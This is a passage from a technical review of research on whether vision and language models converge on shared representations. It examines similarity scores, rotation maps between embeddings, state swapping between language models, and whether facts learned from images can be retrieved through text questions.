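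The study examines several languages within one model, so it does not show that the same happens between text and pictures. It does suggest that the last layer, the only one the JEPA comparison covers, is a poor guide to earlier layers.

Style, the detail that varies between observations of the same scene, is a nuisance for alignment but can help a model predict text. In an artificial task by Xu where style also helped to predict a token, an encoder trained to match observations represented the scene much more cleanly than one trained on next-token prediction. With a simple linear readout, however, it predicted tokens worse, by 0.29 nats (about 0.42 bits) per token. This disadvantage disappeared when style had no bearing on the token. Training that improves agreement with vision can therefore make an encoder worse at predicting text.

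### Tests on the same texts

Balestriero and LeCun trained text encoders of the same size on the same texts but with different positive pairs. In the largest test, the texts were the original alt text and two descriptions by LLaVA, a vision-language model, for each of 940 million web images. None of the encoders received images. The table gives their mutual nearest-neighbour scores with DINOv2 on WIT-1024 (k = 10).

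| Text model | Score |
|---|---|
| JEPA with 109 million parameters, texts matched by image | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.151 |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.124 |
| Next-token prediction, same size and texts as the JEPA | 0.111 |
| JEPA, two masked copies of one text | 0.088 |

The small encoder also scored higher than both large language models on 5,000 COCO photographs and when CLIP's image encoders replaced DINOv2. It produces only embeddings, not text, so agreement with vision models is not simply a by-product of general ability.

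Matched captions might help only because they reveal which texts describe the same image. To test this, Balestriero and LeCun trained a next-token model on pairs of captions placed one after the other, each pair describing the same Flickr photograph. Its score against their own image encoder rose only from 0.042 to 0.043, while the JEPA with matched captions reached 0.062.

The claim that matched observations need 42 times fewer samples comes from comparing the JEPA, which reached 0.109 on WIT-1024 after 21.6 million training samples, with next-token prediction, which reached 0.111 after 900 million. The factor is only 14 in text tokens, because each JEPA sample includes three texts. The factor may also be too high, since the next-token model was not scored earlier in training and may have reached a similar score with fewer samples. Li adds that the comparison mixes the effect of the method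 with that of repeated data.

Balestriero and LeCun also fitted a formula for how often the nearest caption to a Flickr photograph is the correct one, after a single rotation between the encoders:

accuracy = a + d log M + b log(1 + q^α M^β N^γ / c)

M is the number of training samples, N the number of different images behind the texts, and q the share of samples with matched texts. The other letters are fitted constants. The formula predicted 85 new runs with a typical error of 0.0093, about the difference between two runs with different random seeds. At 320 million samples, four times as many as in the longest run used in the fit, it predicted 0.455 for fully matched texts, but the result was 0.418.

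Scale still matters in this formula, because accuracy rises with M even when q is 0. On WIT-1024, however, as the number of images grew from 0.4 million to 51 million, the score rose only with matched texts, from 0.090 to 0.115. Without them, it stayed between 0.054 and 0.057.

### How much the tests support the theorem

A score of 0.184 is far below the score of about 0.5 that two models of the same modality reach, and the score of 1 that the theorem's conclusion requires. No experiment meets the theorem's conditions, because DINOv2 learned from crops, captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and LeJEPA does not use whitening. The low score therefore does not contradict the theorem, nor does the improvement confirm it.

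A test on video clips came closer, because a clip provides several frames and several captions. The score was 0.067 when both encoders learned from matched observations, 0.059 when only the text encoder did, 0.043 when only the image encoder did, and 0.039 when neither did. The scores fell in the predicted order, but with only 7,000 training clips, all of them were low. DINOv2 agreed more with an image encoder trained on crops than with one trained on different frames, which also fits the idea that agreement depends on having similar pairs.

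The source of the matched texts is a more serious problem. LLaVA processes images through CLIP, so its descriptions carry information learned from training on images and text together. The following scores are for a smaller encoder with 33 million parameters.

| Texts | Images | Matched texts | Masked copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt text and two LLaVA descriptions | 50 million | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Two LLaVA descriptions | 50 million | 0.096 | 0.092 |
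| Alt text and a paraphrase of it | 2.2 million | 0.060 | 0.055 (alt text only) |

Matching doubles the score only in the first row, where it joins alt text to a description of the picture. In the other two rows, it adds about 0.005. Wikipedia captions resemble alt text, so the encoder may gain mainly by learning what images with such captions tend to show. That gain would still come from the choice of pairs, but it would depend on a model that has seen the images. Matching helped much more on Flickr captions written by people, where it raised the score with DINOv2 from 0.132 to 0.232.

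The headline result also depends on the settings. A fourth run with twice the weight on the Gaussian penalty scored only 0.121 on WIT-1024, and Balestriero and LeCun chose the lower weight for later runs after seeing this. The four runs average 0.168, still above every language model they tested. They disclose the failed run and the tuning, but they tuned settings only for the JEPA with matched texts. Both are leading developers of JEPAs and work at AMI Labs.

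### What representations might align toward

In the theorem, the shared endpoint consists of the leading eigenvectors of the normalised matrix, so different positive pairs would give a different endpoint. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, by three MIT researchers outside the group that proposed the hypothesis, offers an endpoint that depends only on the items. It treats each item as having a short list of attributes. The Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is a tourist attraction and a piece of transport infrastructure. A model's representation of item X is then

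f(X) = A (Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + η(X)

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros that marks which attributes the item has, and it is the same for every model. M(X) lists the weight that a particular model gives each attribute (⊙ means multiplying entry by entry), and A holds the direction in which that model represents each attribute. The last term, η(X), is noise from limited training data.

This model explains why neighbours might agree when distances do not. Two items that share many attributes are close in any good model, but how close depends on the model's weights. Suppose each item has 100 attributes of roughly equal weight, and that noise and overlap between directions can change a similarity by at most 0.1. Two items that share at least 50 attributes have a similarity of at least 0.4 in every model, and two that share fewer than 30 never reach 0.4. A pair that shares between 30 and 50 may reach 0.4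 in one model but not in another. In a very large gallery, the candidates for an item's nearest neighbour may all share nearly the same number of attributes with it, so small differences between models would decide which is nearest. This would fit the fall in agreement that Koepke and colleagues found.

The researchers tested the model with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large set. Across 30 representations of COCO items, the sparse features usually agreed on neighbours more than the original embeddings did, especially between modalities. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed less about rare words. Agreement fell roughly in proportion to 1/√frequency, as it would if the disagreement were ordinary estimation error.

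The evidence about rare words involves only text, and the largest models had 4 billion parameters. For the present question, the framework's main weakness is that it assumes a shared attribute list without deriving it. A photograph of a spaniel shows its colour and posture, but the caption may mention neither, so the two inputs need not have the same Z. The theorem makes a similar assumption when it requires lossless rendering. Training encoders on the same scenes with different positive pairs could help compare the two accounts. The attribute model would be favoured if the sparse features stayed the same and only their weights changed. If the features themselves changed, the choice of pairs would matter more than the attributes of the items.

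## Similar, translatable and interchangeable representations

Similarity scores compare two arrangements but carry nothing from one model to the other. In practice, it would matter more whether a researcher could convert a vision model's embeddings into a language model's, or let one model work with the other's internal states. These are different relations between two models:

- Two representations are similar if they get a high score on a measure such as the mutual nearest-neighbour score.
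- They are translatable if a simple map, fitted on some items, also carries new items from one model to the right place in the other. "Simple" here means a linear map or, more strictly, a rotation.
- They are interchangeable if one model can use the other's states in place of its own and still produce the right output.

### Why a high score is not enough

Two representations can be similar by the mutual nearest-neighbour score but not translatable. Suppose a vision model places pictures on a line, with 11 dogs close to 0, 11 cats close to 10, 11 lorries close to 20 and 11 buses close to 30. A language model places the captions in the same way, except that the buses are close to −10. If both models arrange the items within each group identically, every item has the same ten nearest neighbours in both, so the score is 1. A linear map fitted on the dogs, cats and lorries works perfectly for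 those groups, but it sends the pictures of buses to 30, where the nearest captions are about lorries.

A translation that accounts for nearly all the variance can also lose information that the receiving model needs. Suppose a model's state has two coordinates. The first is 10 for dogs and −10 for vehicles, and the second is 0.1 for spaniels and −0.1 for terriers. A map from another model reproduces the first coordinate exactly but always gives 0 for the second. It accounts for more than 99.9% of the variance, even on new items. But if the next layer multiplies the second coordinate by 100 to choose the breed name, the model can no longer distinguish spaniels from terriers.

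*On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026), which concerns passing internal states between language models, makes the same point. Shared structure "does not guarantee effective information transfer", because the state must also contain what the task requires in a form the receiving model can use.

Conversely, a low score does not rule out translation, because a linear map can undo the kind of stretching that lowers CKA.

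### One rotation from pictures to captions

*Linearly mapping from image to text space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) connected image encoders to language models with a linear map. Many vision-language models now contain a trained adapter of this kind. As Gideoni and colleagues point out, such an adapter may simply memorise which visual features go with which words. It is evidence of shared structure only if it works for items it was not trained on.

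Balestriero and LeCun tested this with an image captioner. They trained a decoder on text alone to reconstruct a caption from its embedding. To caption a picture, they embed it with DINOv2 and DINOv3, rotate the result into the text encoder's space and run the decoder. The rotation is the only part they fitted on image-caption pairs, about 30,000 of them from Flickr. (The two spaces differ in dimension, so the map also discards some directions.)

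The best version reached a CIDEr score of 0.838 on COCO, although the pairs came from Flickr. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches human-written captions, giving more weight to distinctive phrases. An earlier version scored 0.668, compared with 0.038 for a random rotation. Two captioners built on CLIP score 0.912 and 0.918, but CLIP's encoders were trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

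A comparison with less restricted maps is more informative about the geometry. With one version of the decoder, Balestriero and LeCun fitted three kinds of map on the same Flickr pairs:

| Map | CIDEr on Flickr | CIDEr on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.504 | 0.802 |
| Unconstrained linear map | 0.531 | 0.635 |
| Two-layer network | 0.498 | 0.585 |

The unconstrained map does slightly better than the rotation on Flickr, where it can adapt to the collection's peculiarities, and much worse on COCO. A rotation cannot stretch or squeeze the space, so it can adapt less. The rotation's success on new pictures suggests that much of the structure the two spaces share is the same up to a rotation.

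The translation is much less accurate than one would guess from the captions. In the first version, a picture's rotated embedding and its caption's embedding had an average cosine similarity of about 0.3. This is far from 1 but well above chance, since two unrelated vectors in the text encoder's 384 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.05 of zero. Balestriero and LeCun prepared the decoder for such errors by adding noise about three times as long as the embedding during training. The captioner therefore works partly because its decoder can produce a sensible sentence from a very inaccurate vector. The text encoder had also learned partly from LLaVA's descriptions, so it was not entirely independent of paired data.

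### Finding the map without pairs

If the two arrangements are similar and distinctive enough, researchers should be able to match them without any known pairs. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this with whole categories. For each category, they averaged a vision model's embeddings of all the pictures and, separately, a language model's embeddings of several phrases naming it. They then searched for the assignment of names to picture categories that made the two sets of distances agree best.

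Ten categories allow 3,628,800 assignments, few enough to check them all. DINOv2 reached 80% accuracy on one set of ten categories and 100% on another, compared with 10% for random guessing. Most other vision models also did better than chance.

For larger problems, the researchers started with 100 categories and selected subsets on which the two models' distances already agreed well. Matching was accurate mostly for subsets of fewer than 40 categories. These results show that vision and language models arrange some sets of categories alike, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers needed the correct answers to choose those sets.

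Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, extended the idea to individual pictures and captions. Isola, the senior author of the 2024 hypothesis, is among the authors. Their method, GeoWarP, works as follows:

1. Embed pictures from one half of a COCO training set and captions from the other half, so that no picture's own caption is present.
2. Sort each cloud of points into 30 clusters, and match the cluster centres so that CKA between them is as high as possible. Repeat this 30 times with new samples and combine the results.
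3. Use the matched clusters to guess which captions might go with which pictures, and fit a rotation to these guesses.
4. Rotate a batch of 10,000 pictures, match them to captions again, and refit the rotation. Repeat this 100 times.

The clusters are essential for identifying the rotation. Balestriero and LeCun prove that a whitened cloud stays whitened after any rotation, so its averages and correlations fit every rotation equally well. The positions of dense regions and gaps distinguish one rotation from another.

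Schnaus and colleagues measured a map's error as the average share of captions that end up closer to a picture than its own caption does. A perfect map has an error of 0 and a random one 0.5. The average error across 21 pairs of vision and language models was 0.154. In a test set of 40,504 captions, this means that about 6,200 are closer to a picture than the right one, on average. CLIP's error was 0.0006, or about 24 captions. An older method, vec2vec, which was designed to translate between text encoders, was close to chance on pictures and text.

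The pictures and captions can come from different datasets. With COCO pictures and captions from another dataset, the average error rose only to 0.236. But the recovered match usually gets only the type of scene and the broad category of object right, which fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that vision and language models agree mainly on coarse structure. The same method had an error of 0.0000 between text encoders.

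Part of the remaining error comes from the search, not the representations. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran GeoWarP's search on 21 pairs of encoders with five random seeds each. Of the 105 runs, 68 failed, meaning their error exceeded 0.05. They then combined seven sets of vision embeddings into one space and three sets of text embeddings into another. This requires no image-text pairs, because all the vision encoders process the same pictures and all the text encoders process the same texts. They searched for one rotation between the two combined spaces and used it to derive a map for each pair of encoders.

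None of the 105 resulting maps failed, and the average error fell from 0.146 to 0.010, or about 400 captions out of 40,504. The individual encoders had not changed, so the earlier failures did not mean that those encoders lacked a common structure. The combined spaces were also more alike (CKA of 0.73) than any pair of individual encoders (0.48 to 0.68), presumably because combining encoders averages out some of their peculiarities.

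One of the text encoders, MPNet, was trained on a billion sentence pairs that included COCO captions. If those pairs put together captions of the same picture, its training indirectly indicated which texts describe the same scene. This can't explain the whole result, because Qwen3-8B, a general language model, matched DINOv2 better than MPNet did.

Balestriero and LeCun ran GeoWarP unchanged with their own text encoders. The table gives the results with DINOv2 as the vision model. ImageNet-100 accuracy is the share of pictures whose correct category ranks in the top five out of 100, so chance is 5%.

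| Text encoder | Error on COCO | ImageNet-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA trained on texts matched by image | 0.018 | 64.4% |
| JEPA trained on masked copies of one text | 0.026 | 46.7% |
| Next-token prediction on the same texts | 0.287 | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.018 | 47.6% |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.006 | 68.7% |

The 64.4% is higher than the results of Schnaus and colleagues, who reported at most 56% for any combination of models and data. However, the JEPA and Qwen3-8B had the same error on COCO. The JEPA did better at sorting pictures into categories, possibly because it had learned from descriptions of web images covering many more kinds of object.

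Across several scientific fields, CKA accounted for 69% of the variation in how well GeoWarP worked, but calculating CKA requires known pairs. Schnaus and colleagues also have no reliable way to tell from unpaired data whether a match will succeed. A user without pairs may therefore get a map that looks reliable but is wrong.

### Directions that change a model's output

The work above concerns how models represent their inputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) instead examines how their internal states affect their output.

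Suppose we change a language model's state at some layer by a small amount δ. To a first approximation, the final state changes by Jδ. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final state with respect to the earlier one, here averaged over many texts. The model scores each word t by taking the inner product of its final state with a vector u_t. Leaving aside a final rescaling, the change in the word's score is therefore

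⟨u_t, Jδ⟩ = ⟨v_t, δ⟩, where v_t = Jᵀu_t

The vector v_t is the direction in which a small change at the earlier layer most increases the model's tendency to produce the word. Murphy and Brostow call the arrangement of these vectors the model's J-space, or Jacobian space. An image classifier also has a J-space, with its output categories in place of words.

Language models from different families have similar J-spaces, with an average CKA of 0.78 in their later layers. To test whether one model's J-space vectors also work in another, Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between the two models on 6,000 words and applied it to 300 others. They then compared the vectors' side effects on related and unrelated words. For example, pushing a model toward "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". At middle depth, the side effects of the rotated vectors had a correlation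 of 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own vectors. The best unconstrained linear map reached 0.85, so the rotation did about 92% as well.

They then transferred vectors from language models into Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. In one test, they placed two photographs of dogs side by side and added Llama-3.1-8B's rotated vector for "elephant" minus "dog" to the left half. Qwen3-VL then identified the animal on the left as an elephant and the one on the right as a dog. Across 24 pairs of objects and four language models, 92% of these tests succeeded. But Qwen3-VL was trained on paired images and text, so this result does not show that separately trained models represent the world alike.

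The better test of the hypothesis used 19 image classifiers trained on ImageNet without text. A rotated vector from a language model raised the odds of the intended category about twentyfold, and rotated vectors from the classifiers had a similar effect on the language models. The rotation was 84–85% as effective as the best linear map.

However, the rotated vectors had only 20–23% as much effect on the score as the receiving model's own vectors. The best linear map achieved 23–27%, so a rotation achieves most of what a linear map can between these models. About two-thirds of the rise in score was also shared with closely related categories, so the vector for one breed of dog largely raised the scores for dogs in general.

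A more serious limitation is that human categories may be responsible for much of the agreement, up to a rotation, between language and vision models. The classifiers never processed text, but they learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories that people had named. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned without such labels, showed no agreement with language models in J-space, scoring lower than networks with randomised layers (0.140 against 0.174).

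### When an exact map exists

Gideoni and colleagues argue that no linear map can align vision and language representations. Their argument starts from two theorems. Let vᵢ be one model's embedding of concept i, such as the average of its embeddings of many zebra pictures. Let wᵢ be the other model's embedding of the same concept.

A linear map that preserves distances and carries each vᵢ to wᵢ exists if and only if the two tables of inner products are equal, so that ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ = ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ for every pair.

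The other theorem covers linear maps that may also stretch or squeeze. A linear map T with T(vᵢ) = wᵢ for all concepts exists if and only if every linear relation carries over:

if Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ = 0, then Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ = 0

For example, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the first model, the same must hold in the second. One direction of the proof follows from applying T to both sides of a relation, which gives the same relation among the wᵢ. For the other direction, we choose a set of concepts that are linearly independent in the first model and whose combinations give all the others. Because they are independent, we can define T to send each of them to its vector in the second model. Every other concept is a combination of these, and the same combination holds in the second model, so T sends that concept to its vector there too.

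The theorem about inner products follows because the squared length of Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ depends only on the coefficients aᵢ and the inner products between the vectors vᵢ. If those inner products are equal in both models, a combination that is zero in one model is zero in the other with the same coefficients.

Two models can share the same ordinary analogies even when no linear map takes one model's representations to the other's. Suppose the first model places four concepts at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second places them at (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2). In both models, the step from the first concept to the second equals the step from the third to the fourth. But the fourth concept is four times the first only in the first model, so no linear map takes the first model's representations to the second's.

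### How far real models are from the exact condition

Gideoni and colleagues used their COCO comparison to show that the tables differ. The table gives the typical (root mean square) difference between two models' cosine similarities, relative to the difference between two text models.

| Models compared | Relative difference |
|---|---|
| Two text models | 1.0 |
| Two sizes of DINOv3 | 1.3 |
| DINOv3 and a text model | 3.3 |
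| CLIP's image and text encoders | 2.9 |
| DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder | 10.9 |

In the last row, DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder processed identical pictures, yet they differed more than three times as much as DINOv3 and the text model did. Much of this difference may arise because the measure does not correct for one model giving generally higher cosine similarities than another. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the threefold gap between pictures and text comes from their different information.

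The tables differ, so no rotation can match the two models exactly, but this has little bearing on how useful an approximate match can be. Gideoni and colleagues show that if we scale both centred tables to length 1, the squared difference between them is 2(1 − CKA). For the encoders that Yin and colleagues tested, with CKA between 0.48 and 0.68, it ranges from 0.64 to 1.04, far from the 0 of an exact match. Yet maps built from rotations ranked the right caption above 99% of the others on average.

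### Analogies in pictures and in text

Gideoni and colleagues also tested whether relations carry over from words to images. To build their dataset, VisLingA, they took a standard set of word analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", and collected about five to ten pictures of each concept from Wikimedia Commons. The dataset contains 15,455 analogies among 746 concepts. They averaged a vision model's embeddings of each concept's pictures and computed, for example, queen − king + man. They counted an analogy as solved if the right concept was among the ten nearest to the result.

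All the text models solved more than 75% of the analogies, and all the vision models solved fewer than 45%. Guessing would solve about 1.3%. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that no linear map can preserve all the concepts, because the relations between concepts are not the same in text and vision models.

This conclusion goes further than the theorem allows, for two reasons. First, the condition concerns relations in the space where the map starts, so an analogy that holds in text but not in pictures rules out an exact map from text to pictures, but not one from pictures to text. Second, the theorem is about exact relations, and analogies in real embeddings are only approximate. An average-sized vision model's embeddings have 768 coordinates, so its embeddings of 746 concepts may well be linearly independent. If they are, no exact relation holds among them, and the theorem guarantees a linear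 map that fits every concept. Such a map might do no more than pair up those 746 concepts, so only a test on new concepts can show whether it captures shared structure.

Averaged photographs may also represent some of the concepts poorly. The analogy "Paris is to France as London is to the UK" depends on which city is the capital, and no photograph shows that. A few pictures of France might include a vineyard, a beach and a street, and their average need not resemble any picture of France. Gideoni and colleagues themselves suggest that abstract concepts, countries and cities probably account for much of the difference.

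The test is therefore good evidence that text contains relations that pictures do not show, which counts against complete agreement, but it is poor evidence that vision models organise visible things differently. To test that second claim, researchers could keep only the analogies that people can solve from the pictures alone. If vision models still did much worse than text models on those, missing information would not explain the difference.

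Gideoni and colleagues dispute only the claim that the agreement is complete. They accept that partial agreement probably holds, and they found that larger vision models tended to solve slightly more analogies.

### Concepts missing from the paired data

Their other experiment tests translation more directly. If a vision model and a language model both represent zebras, an adapter trained on pictures and captions of other things should connect the two representations, just as a map between English and Spanish can translate words it was not fitted on.

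Gideoni and colleagues removed a few concepts from the paired training data and tested whether the combined model could still name them. In the two small settings, they trained only an adapter between a frozen image classifier and GPT-2. In the large setting, they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with an image classifier in place of its CLIP encoder.

| Setting | Concepts absent from the pairs | Full training data |
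|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 1,000 prompts, small model | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Captioning, small model | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| Describing pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.5% | 87.3% |

This is the strongest evidence against easy translation, because the vision and language models had each learned the missing concepts. The test counts an answer as correct only if it contains the concept's name, so LLaVA failed when it described a pizza as a "round pie with a crust" and an umbrella as a colourful kite. But these are near misses of the sort one would expect from a coarse translation. Even the 3.8% is well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 prompts.

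The training may also have contributed to the failure. If an adapter never receives a picture with the target "pizza", training does not push it to produce states that lead to that word, and it can learn to use the words that do occur. In Balestriero and LeCun's captioning experiments, freer maps transferred to a new collection much worse than a rotation did. Repeating the missing-concept test with a rotation would show whether the failure comes mainly from the representations or from the adapter's freedom.

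Another result supports the practical value of similarity scores. Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different vision models of the same architecture. Versions whose vision model had a higher mutual nearest-neighbour score with the language model tended to do better on four benchmarks known to be difficult for vision-language models, with tasks such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. The correlation was close to zero on two tests of visual reasoning, so generally better vision models probably do not fully explain the better results. The study did not vary a vision model's alignment while holding everything else constant, so it remains uncertain whether alignment caused them.

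### Swapping states between language models

Interchangeability is the strictest of the three relations. Model stitching tests it imperfectly, because the trained layer between the two networks can learn part of the task.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, avoided this problem by fitting a rotation directly between two language models' states, without training on the task. For example, one model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". The researchers take the other model's internal state at the word "France", rotate it, and substitute it for the first model's state at "Germany". The swap has worked if the first model's answer changes to "Paris".

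For a donor state z with mean μ_A, the replacement is

μ_B + sR(z − μ_A)

where μ_B is the mean of the recipient's own states, R is the best-fitting rotation, and s is a single number that adjusts the overall spread. Cheng and colleagues fitted R on fewer than 5,000 facts, chose the layers on a second set, and measured success on a third with different subjects. They tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 language models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, using 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and the authors of books.

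The rotated state produced the donor's answer in a median of 41% of cases (34% to 46% across the pairs), while random and shuffled rotations never exceeded 2.2%. The recipient's own state for "France" reached a median of 55%, presumably because swapping one state at one layer leaves other traces of "Germany" in the model, so 55% is a more realistic upper limit than 100%.

Comparing the rotation with other maps illustrates how translation differs from interchange. Ridge regression, which is fitted to bring the translated state as close as possible to the recipient's own, worked significantly worse than the rotation in 11 of the 20 pairs. After the researchers rescaled its output, it was worse in only three and better in four. A regression fitted to imperfect matches tends to shrink its predictions toward the average, so the translated state can be the closest fit and still be too weak for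 the recipient's later layers to use.

Cheng and colleagues also found that rotating a state from one model to a second and then to a third preserved a median of 99% of the accuracy of rotating it directly from the first to the third. With only 256 principal components per model, the rotation kept a median of 74%. The part of the state that identifies the subject therefore seems to occupy a fairly small subspace that many models share.

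These results are good evidence that language models can use each other's states, but they provide little evidence about whether vision and language models can do the same. All 12 models learned from text, and much of that text probably overlapped.

The term "factual transfer" also overstates what passes between the models. Cheng and colleagues describe factual recall as a lookup, in which the earlier layers build a key for the subject and the later layers use it to retrieve the answer. They transfer only this key from the donor model to the recipient. For example, the donor's state identifies France, and the recipient retrieves "Paris" from its own weights. The main test included only facts that both models could already recall.

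Dark memories are facts that a model stores but fails to produce when asked. Giving the model a rotated state from another model recovered 18% of them. The recovered facts still come from the recipient, which suggests that it sometimes fails because it forms a poor key for the subject.

A comparable experiment across modalities would take DINOv2's state for a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, rotate it, and substitute it for a language model's state at the name of another building. If the language model then named the city as Paris, it would have used a state from a model that never learned from text. This would still only connect a picture to a fact the language model had already learned from text. It wouldn't show that the language model could recall a fact learned only from pictures.

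## Whether text questions can reach facts learned from pictures

If a model represents pictures and words alike, it may seem to follow that a question in words can retrieve what the model learned from pictures. An invented fact makes this reasoning easier to check. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, give the example of a jersey that belongs to "Arvenbrock" and bears the number 10. The training pictures show the number, but no training text mentions it. The inference that the model can still answer "What number is on Arvenbrock's jersey?" has four premises:

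1. The similarity premise: pictures of Arvenbrock's jersey and the words "Arvenbrock's jersey" get similar representations.
2. The storage premise: training on the pictures stores the number in such a way that this representation retrieves it.
3. The cue premise: the words alone then retrieve it too.
4. The expression premise: the model can state in words what it has retrieved.

Similarity scores bear on the similarity premise, and only indirectly on the cue premise.

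### Two separate models

A language model trained only on text cannot reliably give the jersey's number, however closely its geometry matches a vision model's. Imagine two worlds that differ only in the number on this jersey, which is 10 in one and 31 in the other. Nobody has written about the number, so the text is the same in both worlds, and training on it from the same starting values produces the same language model. That model gives the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one. Its similarity to a vision model would be almost the same in both, because changing one jersey number hardly affects the vision model's kernel.

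Similarity scores do not measure which facts either model has stored. Converging models can agree on regularities that appear in both images and text, such as the usual colour of bananas, but an arbitrary fact about one jersey does not appear in the text. Even when *Plato's Key* swapped internal states between language models, it retrieved only facts that the receiving model had already learned.

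### One model with perfect similarity

A single model that learns from both pictures and text could in principle answer the question, because the pictures help shape the model that later processes the words. But the inference then depends on the storage premise, which can fail even if the similarity is perfect.

Suppose the model's internal state has one part for the player and one for the task. A request to draw Arvenbrock's jersey gives the state (3, 1, 0), and a question about the jersey gives (3, 0, 1). The first number marks Arvenbrock, the second marks drawing and the third marks answering. The two states have a cosine similarity of 0.9. If the states for all other players follow the same pattern, the kernel for drawing requests is identical to the kernel for questions, so every similarity measure that compares the kernels gives a perfect score.

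Now suppose training on the pictures creates a unit that supplies the number 10 only if the first two coordinates add up to more than 3.5. A request to draw the jersey gives a sum of 4, which activates the unit, but a question about the jersey gives only 3, so the model can draw the number but cannot state it. No comparison of the two kernels would reveal this problem.

### Facts taught through drawing

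Li and colleagues tested the inference on three unified multimodal models, each of which can understand and generate both images and text. They invented 350 facts, 50 in each of seven categories, and made about 25 pictures for each fact. The models learned to generate these pictures from prompts that named the person or thing but left out the fact. The researchers also trained them on 10,000 unrelated questions and answers to get them used to the test format.

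They then measured textual accessibility, the share of these facts that a model states correctly when asked in text alone. It was 8.9% for BAGEL, 14.6% for GLM-Omni and 20.0% for SenseNova-U1, compared with 16.0% for guessing. When the models drew the answer instead, they were right 31.4%, 54.0% and 61.1% of the time, respectively. The table gives the results by category for SenseNova-U1, the most successful of the three.

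| Kind of fact | Guessing | Stated in text | Drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a font | 16.7% | 20% | 32% |
| Number of items in a collection | 25% | 32% | 34% |
| Shape of a badge | 20% | 20% | 98% |
| Larger of two countries on a map | 50% | 68% | 98% |
| Number on a jersey | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Arrangement of stripes on a flag | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Title of a book | 0% | 0% | 78% |

Li and colleagues conclude that some facts pass directly from pictures to text, but the evidence is weak. Only SenseNova-U1 beat guessing overall, with 70 correct answers where guessing would give about 56. Guessing would score that high in roughly one test out of 80. Nine of the 14 extra correct answers concern the relative size of countries. BAGEL scored far below the guessing level, but that level applies only if a model knows the possible answers, such as the five badge shapes, and BAGEL may not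 have known them.

The evidence for failure is much clearer. SenseNova-U1 drew 88% of the jersey numbers correctly but stated none of them, and GLM-Omni drew 72% and stated 2%. Both models had plainly learned these numbers. The drawing prompt and the question also contained the same name, so the similarity and cue premises were about as easy to satisfy as they can be. The problem must therefore lie mainly in how the models store or express the numbers. BAGEL's results are less informative because it had not learned most of the facts well enough to draw them.

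### Training that connects drawing with answering

Li and colleagues next tried to make the stored facts accessible. They split the people and things in each category into two halves and trained the models further on one half only. One version of this training used text questions with their answers. The other also included responses in which the model draws the person or thing, describes its drawing and then answers. The researchers then tested the models on the second half, whose facts had never appeared in words during training.

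| Model | No additional training | Questions and answers | Drawing, describing and answering | Drawing allowed in the test as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 8.9% | 15.4% | 17.1% | 20.6% |
| GLM-Omni | 14.6% | 12.6% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 20.0% | 28.0% | 28.6% | 34.9% |

The first column covers all 350 facts and the others only the 175 in the test half, so small differences between the first column and the others mean little. BAGEL improved only to 17.1%, about the level of guessing, and it may just have learned which answers are possible. That explanation cannot account for the largest gains of the other two models. SenseNova-U1 rose from 20% to 84% on badge shapes. GLM-Omni rose from 20% to 64% on the same task and from 0% to 40% on the stripes of flags. Additional training on some things can therefore help a model use facts about other things when it answers text questions.

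Jersey numbers and book titles stayed at 0% for all three models after both kinds of additional training. After training on questions and answers, the models could give 72% of the numbers they had learned in words, so they had no general difficulty stating numbers. One possible reason is that a badge has only five possible shapes while a jersey has 100 possible numbers, so a vague trace of the picture is enough to choose a shape but not a number. This explanation is incomplete, because fonts come in only six colours, yet GLM-Omni drew 70% of the font colours correctly and never stated more than 24% correctly.

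Drawing practice seems to be an important part of the training that combines drawing with answering. When Li and colleagues kept the same responses for GLM-Omni but stopped training it to reproduce the images in them, its textual accessibility fell from 26.9% to 13.7%.

The last column of the table gives the results when a model could draw before it answered. Drawing first raised accuracy on jersey numbers from 0% to 4% for BAGEL, 36% for GLM-Omni and 20% for SenseNova-U1. For example, SenseNova-U1 gave the number on one jersey as 69 when it answered directly, but when it drew the jersey first, it read the correct number, 31, from its own picture. A model that draws first doesn't need a direct connection between the stored fact and the words, because it retrieves the fact as a picture and then reads that picture like any other.

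Models were usually more likely to state a fact if they had drawn it correctly. After the combined training, SenseNova-U1 stated 44% of the facts it had drawn correctly and 8% of the others. But these figures combine all seven categories, and SenseNova-U1 did well on shapes and sizes in both pictures and text and failed on flags in both. Those differences between categories would produce such a gap even if drawing and stating were unrelated within each category.

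### Stored but out of reach

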